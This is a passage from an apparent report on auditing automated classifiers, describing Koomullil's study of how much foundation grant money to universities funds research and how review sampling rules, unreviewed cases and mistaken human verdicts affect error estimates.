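Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested these ideas on a problem much like an overseer's. Koomullil wanted to find out how much of the money that US foundations and charities gave to universities was for research. Their tax filings contain 121,070 different descriptions of what grants were for. A rule-based classifier and three language models read all of them, and three people read a sample of 651. The people then discussed the 152 on which they disagreed about whether the grant was for research.

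The four machine readers' totals ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the same human sample, the totals from eight sets of predictions based on them were within $0.4 billion of each other. The three language models tended to make mistakes on the same descriptions. All three differed from the final human answer on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, but would have done so on only 0.2% if their errors had been independent.

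Koomullil then simulated a reviewer with a limited budget, using the human sample as the full set of cases. One rule drew descriptions at random in proportion to the money they covered. A second rule drew them in proportion to that money multiplied by the predictor's uncertainty, which is close to ranking by immediate value except that the selection is random. The table shows the typical error in the estimated total after 100 reviews.

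| Chance of review based on | Calibrated predictor | Overconfident predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.26 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Money × uncertainty | $0.80 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Half one rule, half the other | $0.87 billion | $1.41 billion |

With the overconfident predictor, the second rule almost never drew descriptions on which the predictor was confidently wrong, and any it did draw got a very large weight. Mixing the rules prevented most of the damage from a bad predictor and gave up little of the benefit when the predictor was good.

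The calibrated predictor in this comparison had learned from most of the same human answers. In a stricter test, the labels used to train the predictor counted toward the budget of 100 answers. Choosing cases by money and uncertainty still reduced the error by 42%, but the gain almost disappeared under the strictest limit tried on the predictor's flexibility. The budget counts final answers rather than hours, and each answer took three readings and sometimes a discussion.

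### Cases with no chance of review

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. Koomullil also tried accepting the machine labels that passed a screening rule and sending only some of the rest to the reviewer. When the rule was set to keep errors below 10% of the accepted money, the actual error rate was only 2.6%. But the 95% confidence intervals for the total contained the true figure at most 8% of the time, because they were calculated as if every accepted label were correct. Reviewing a random sample of the accepted labels would have provided an estimate of their error.

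A chance of zero can also arise by accident. If the head of policy skips the random reviews on busy days, posts from those days have no chance of an audit, even if the written rule covers them. OpenAI's quality checks had a similar gap. For each category, auditors checked ten examples that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. Neither group could include undesired content that both the annotators and the model had missed. When moderators escalate posts based on private knowledge, the chance may be above zero, but the platform doesn't know what it is.

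### Verdicts that are themselves wrong

Weights change how many cases a verdict represents, but they can't correct a wrong verdict. In the previous section's example, seeing the forecasts led the head of policy to accept a quarter of the errors. If the same happens in random audits, the estimated error rate will settle at three quarters of the true rate, however many audits the platform runs.

Weights also magnify the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the predictor is wrong on 1% of routine posts, and a hurried head of policy gives the wrong verdict on 2% of those in the audit. Most of these wrong verdicts look like errors by the predictor, so the audit reports an error rate of about 3%. Berrada and colleagues found one clear case in which LURE did worse than random testing, and traced it to many wrong labels in the dataset. A platform should therefore review a surprising audit result again before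 counting it as 250 errors. It should also recheck some of the unsurprising results, because otherwise it would correct only the mistakes that make the predictor look bad.

This problem can be large. With the same sample and method, the separate answers of Koomullil's human readers gave totals of $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion and $14.0 billion. The gap between the highest and lowest was 2.7 times the width of the confidence interval for the final total. A single person's answers, such as an overseer's, also vary. When one reader relabeled 150 of the descriptions some weeks later, without seeing the earlier answers, only 75% got the same label (research, not research or unclear).
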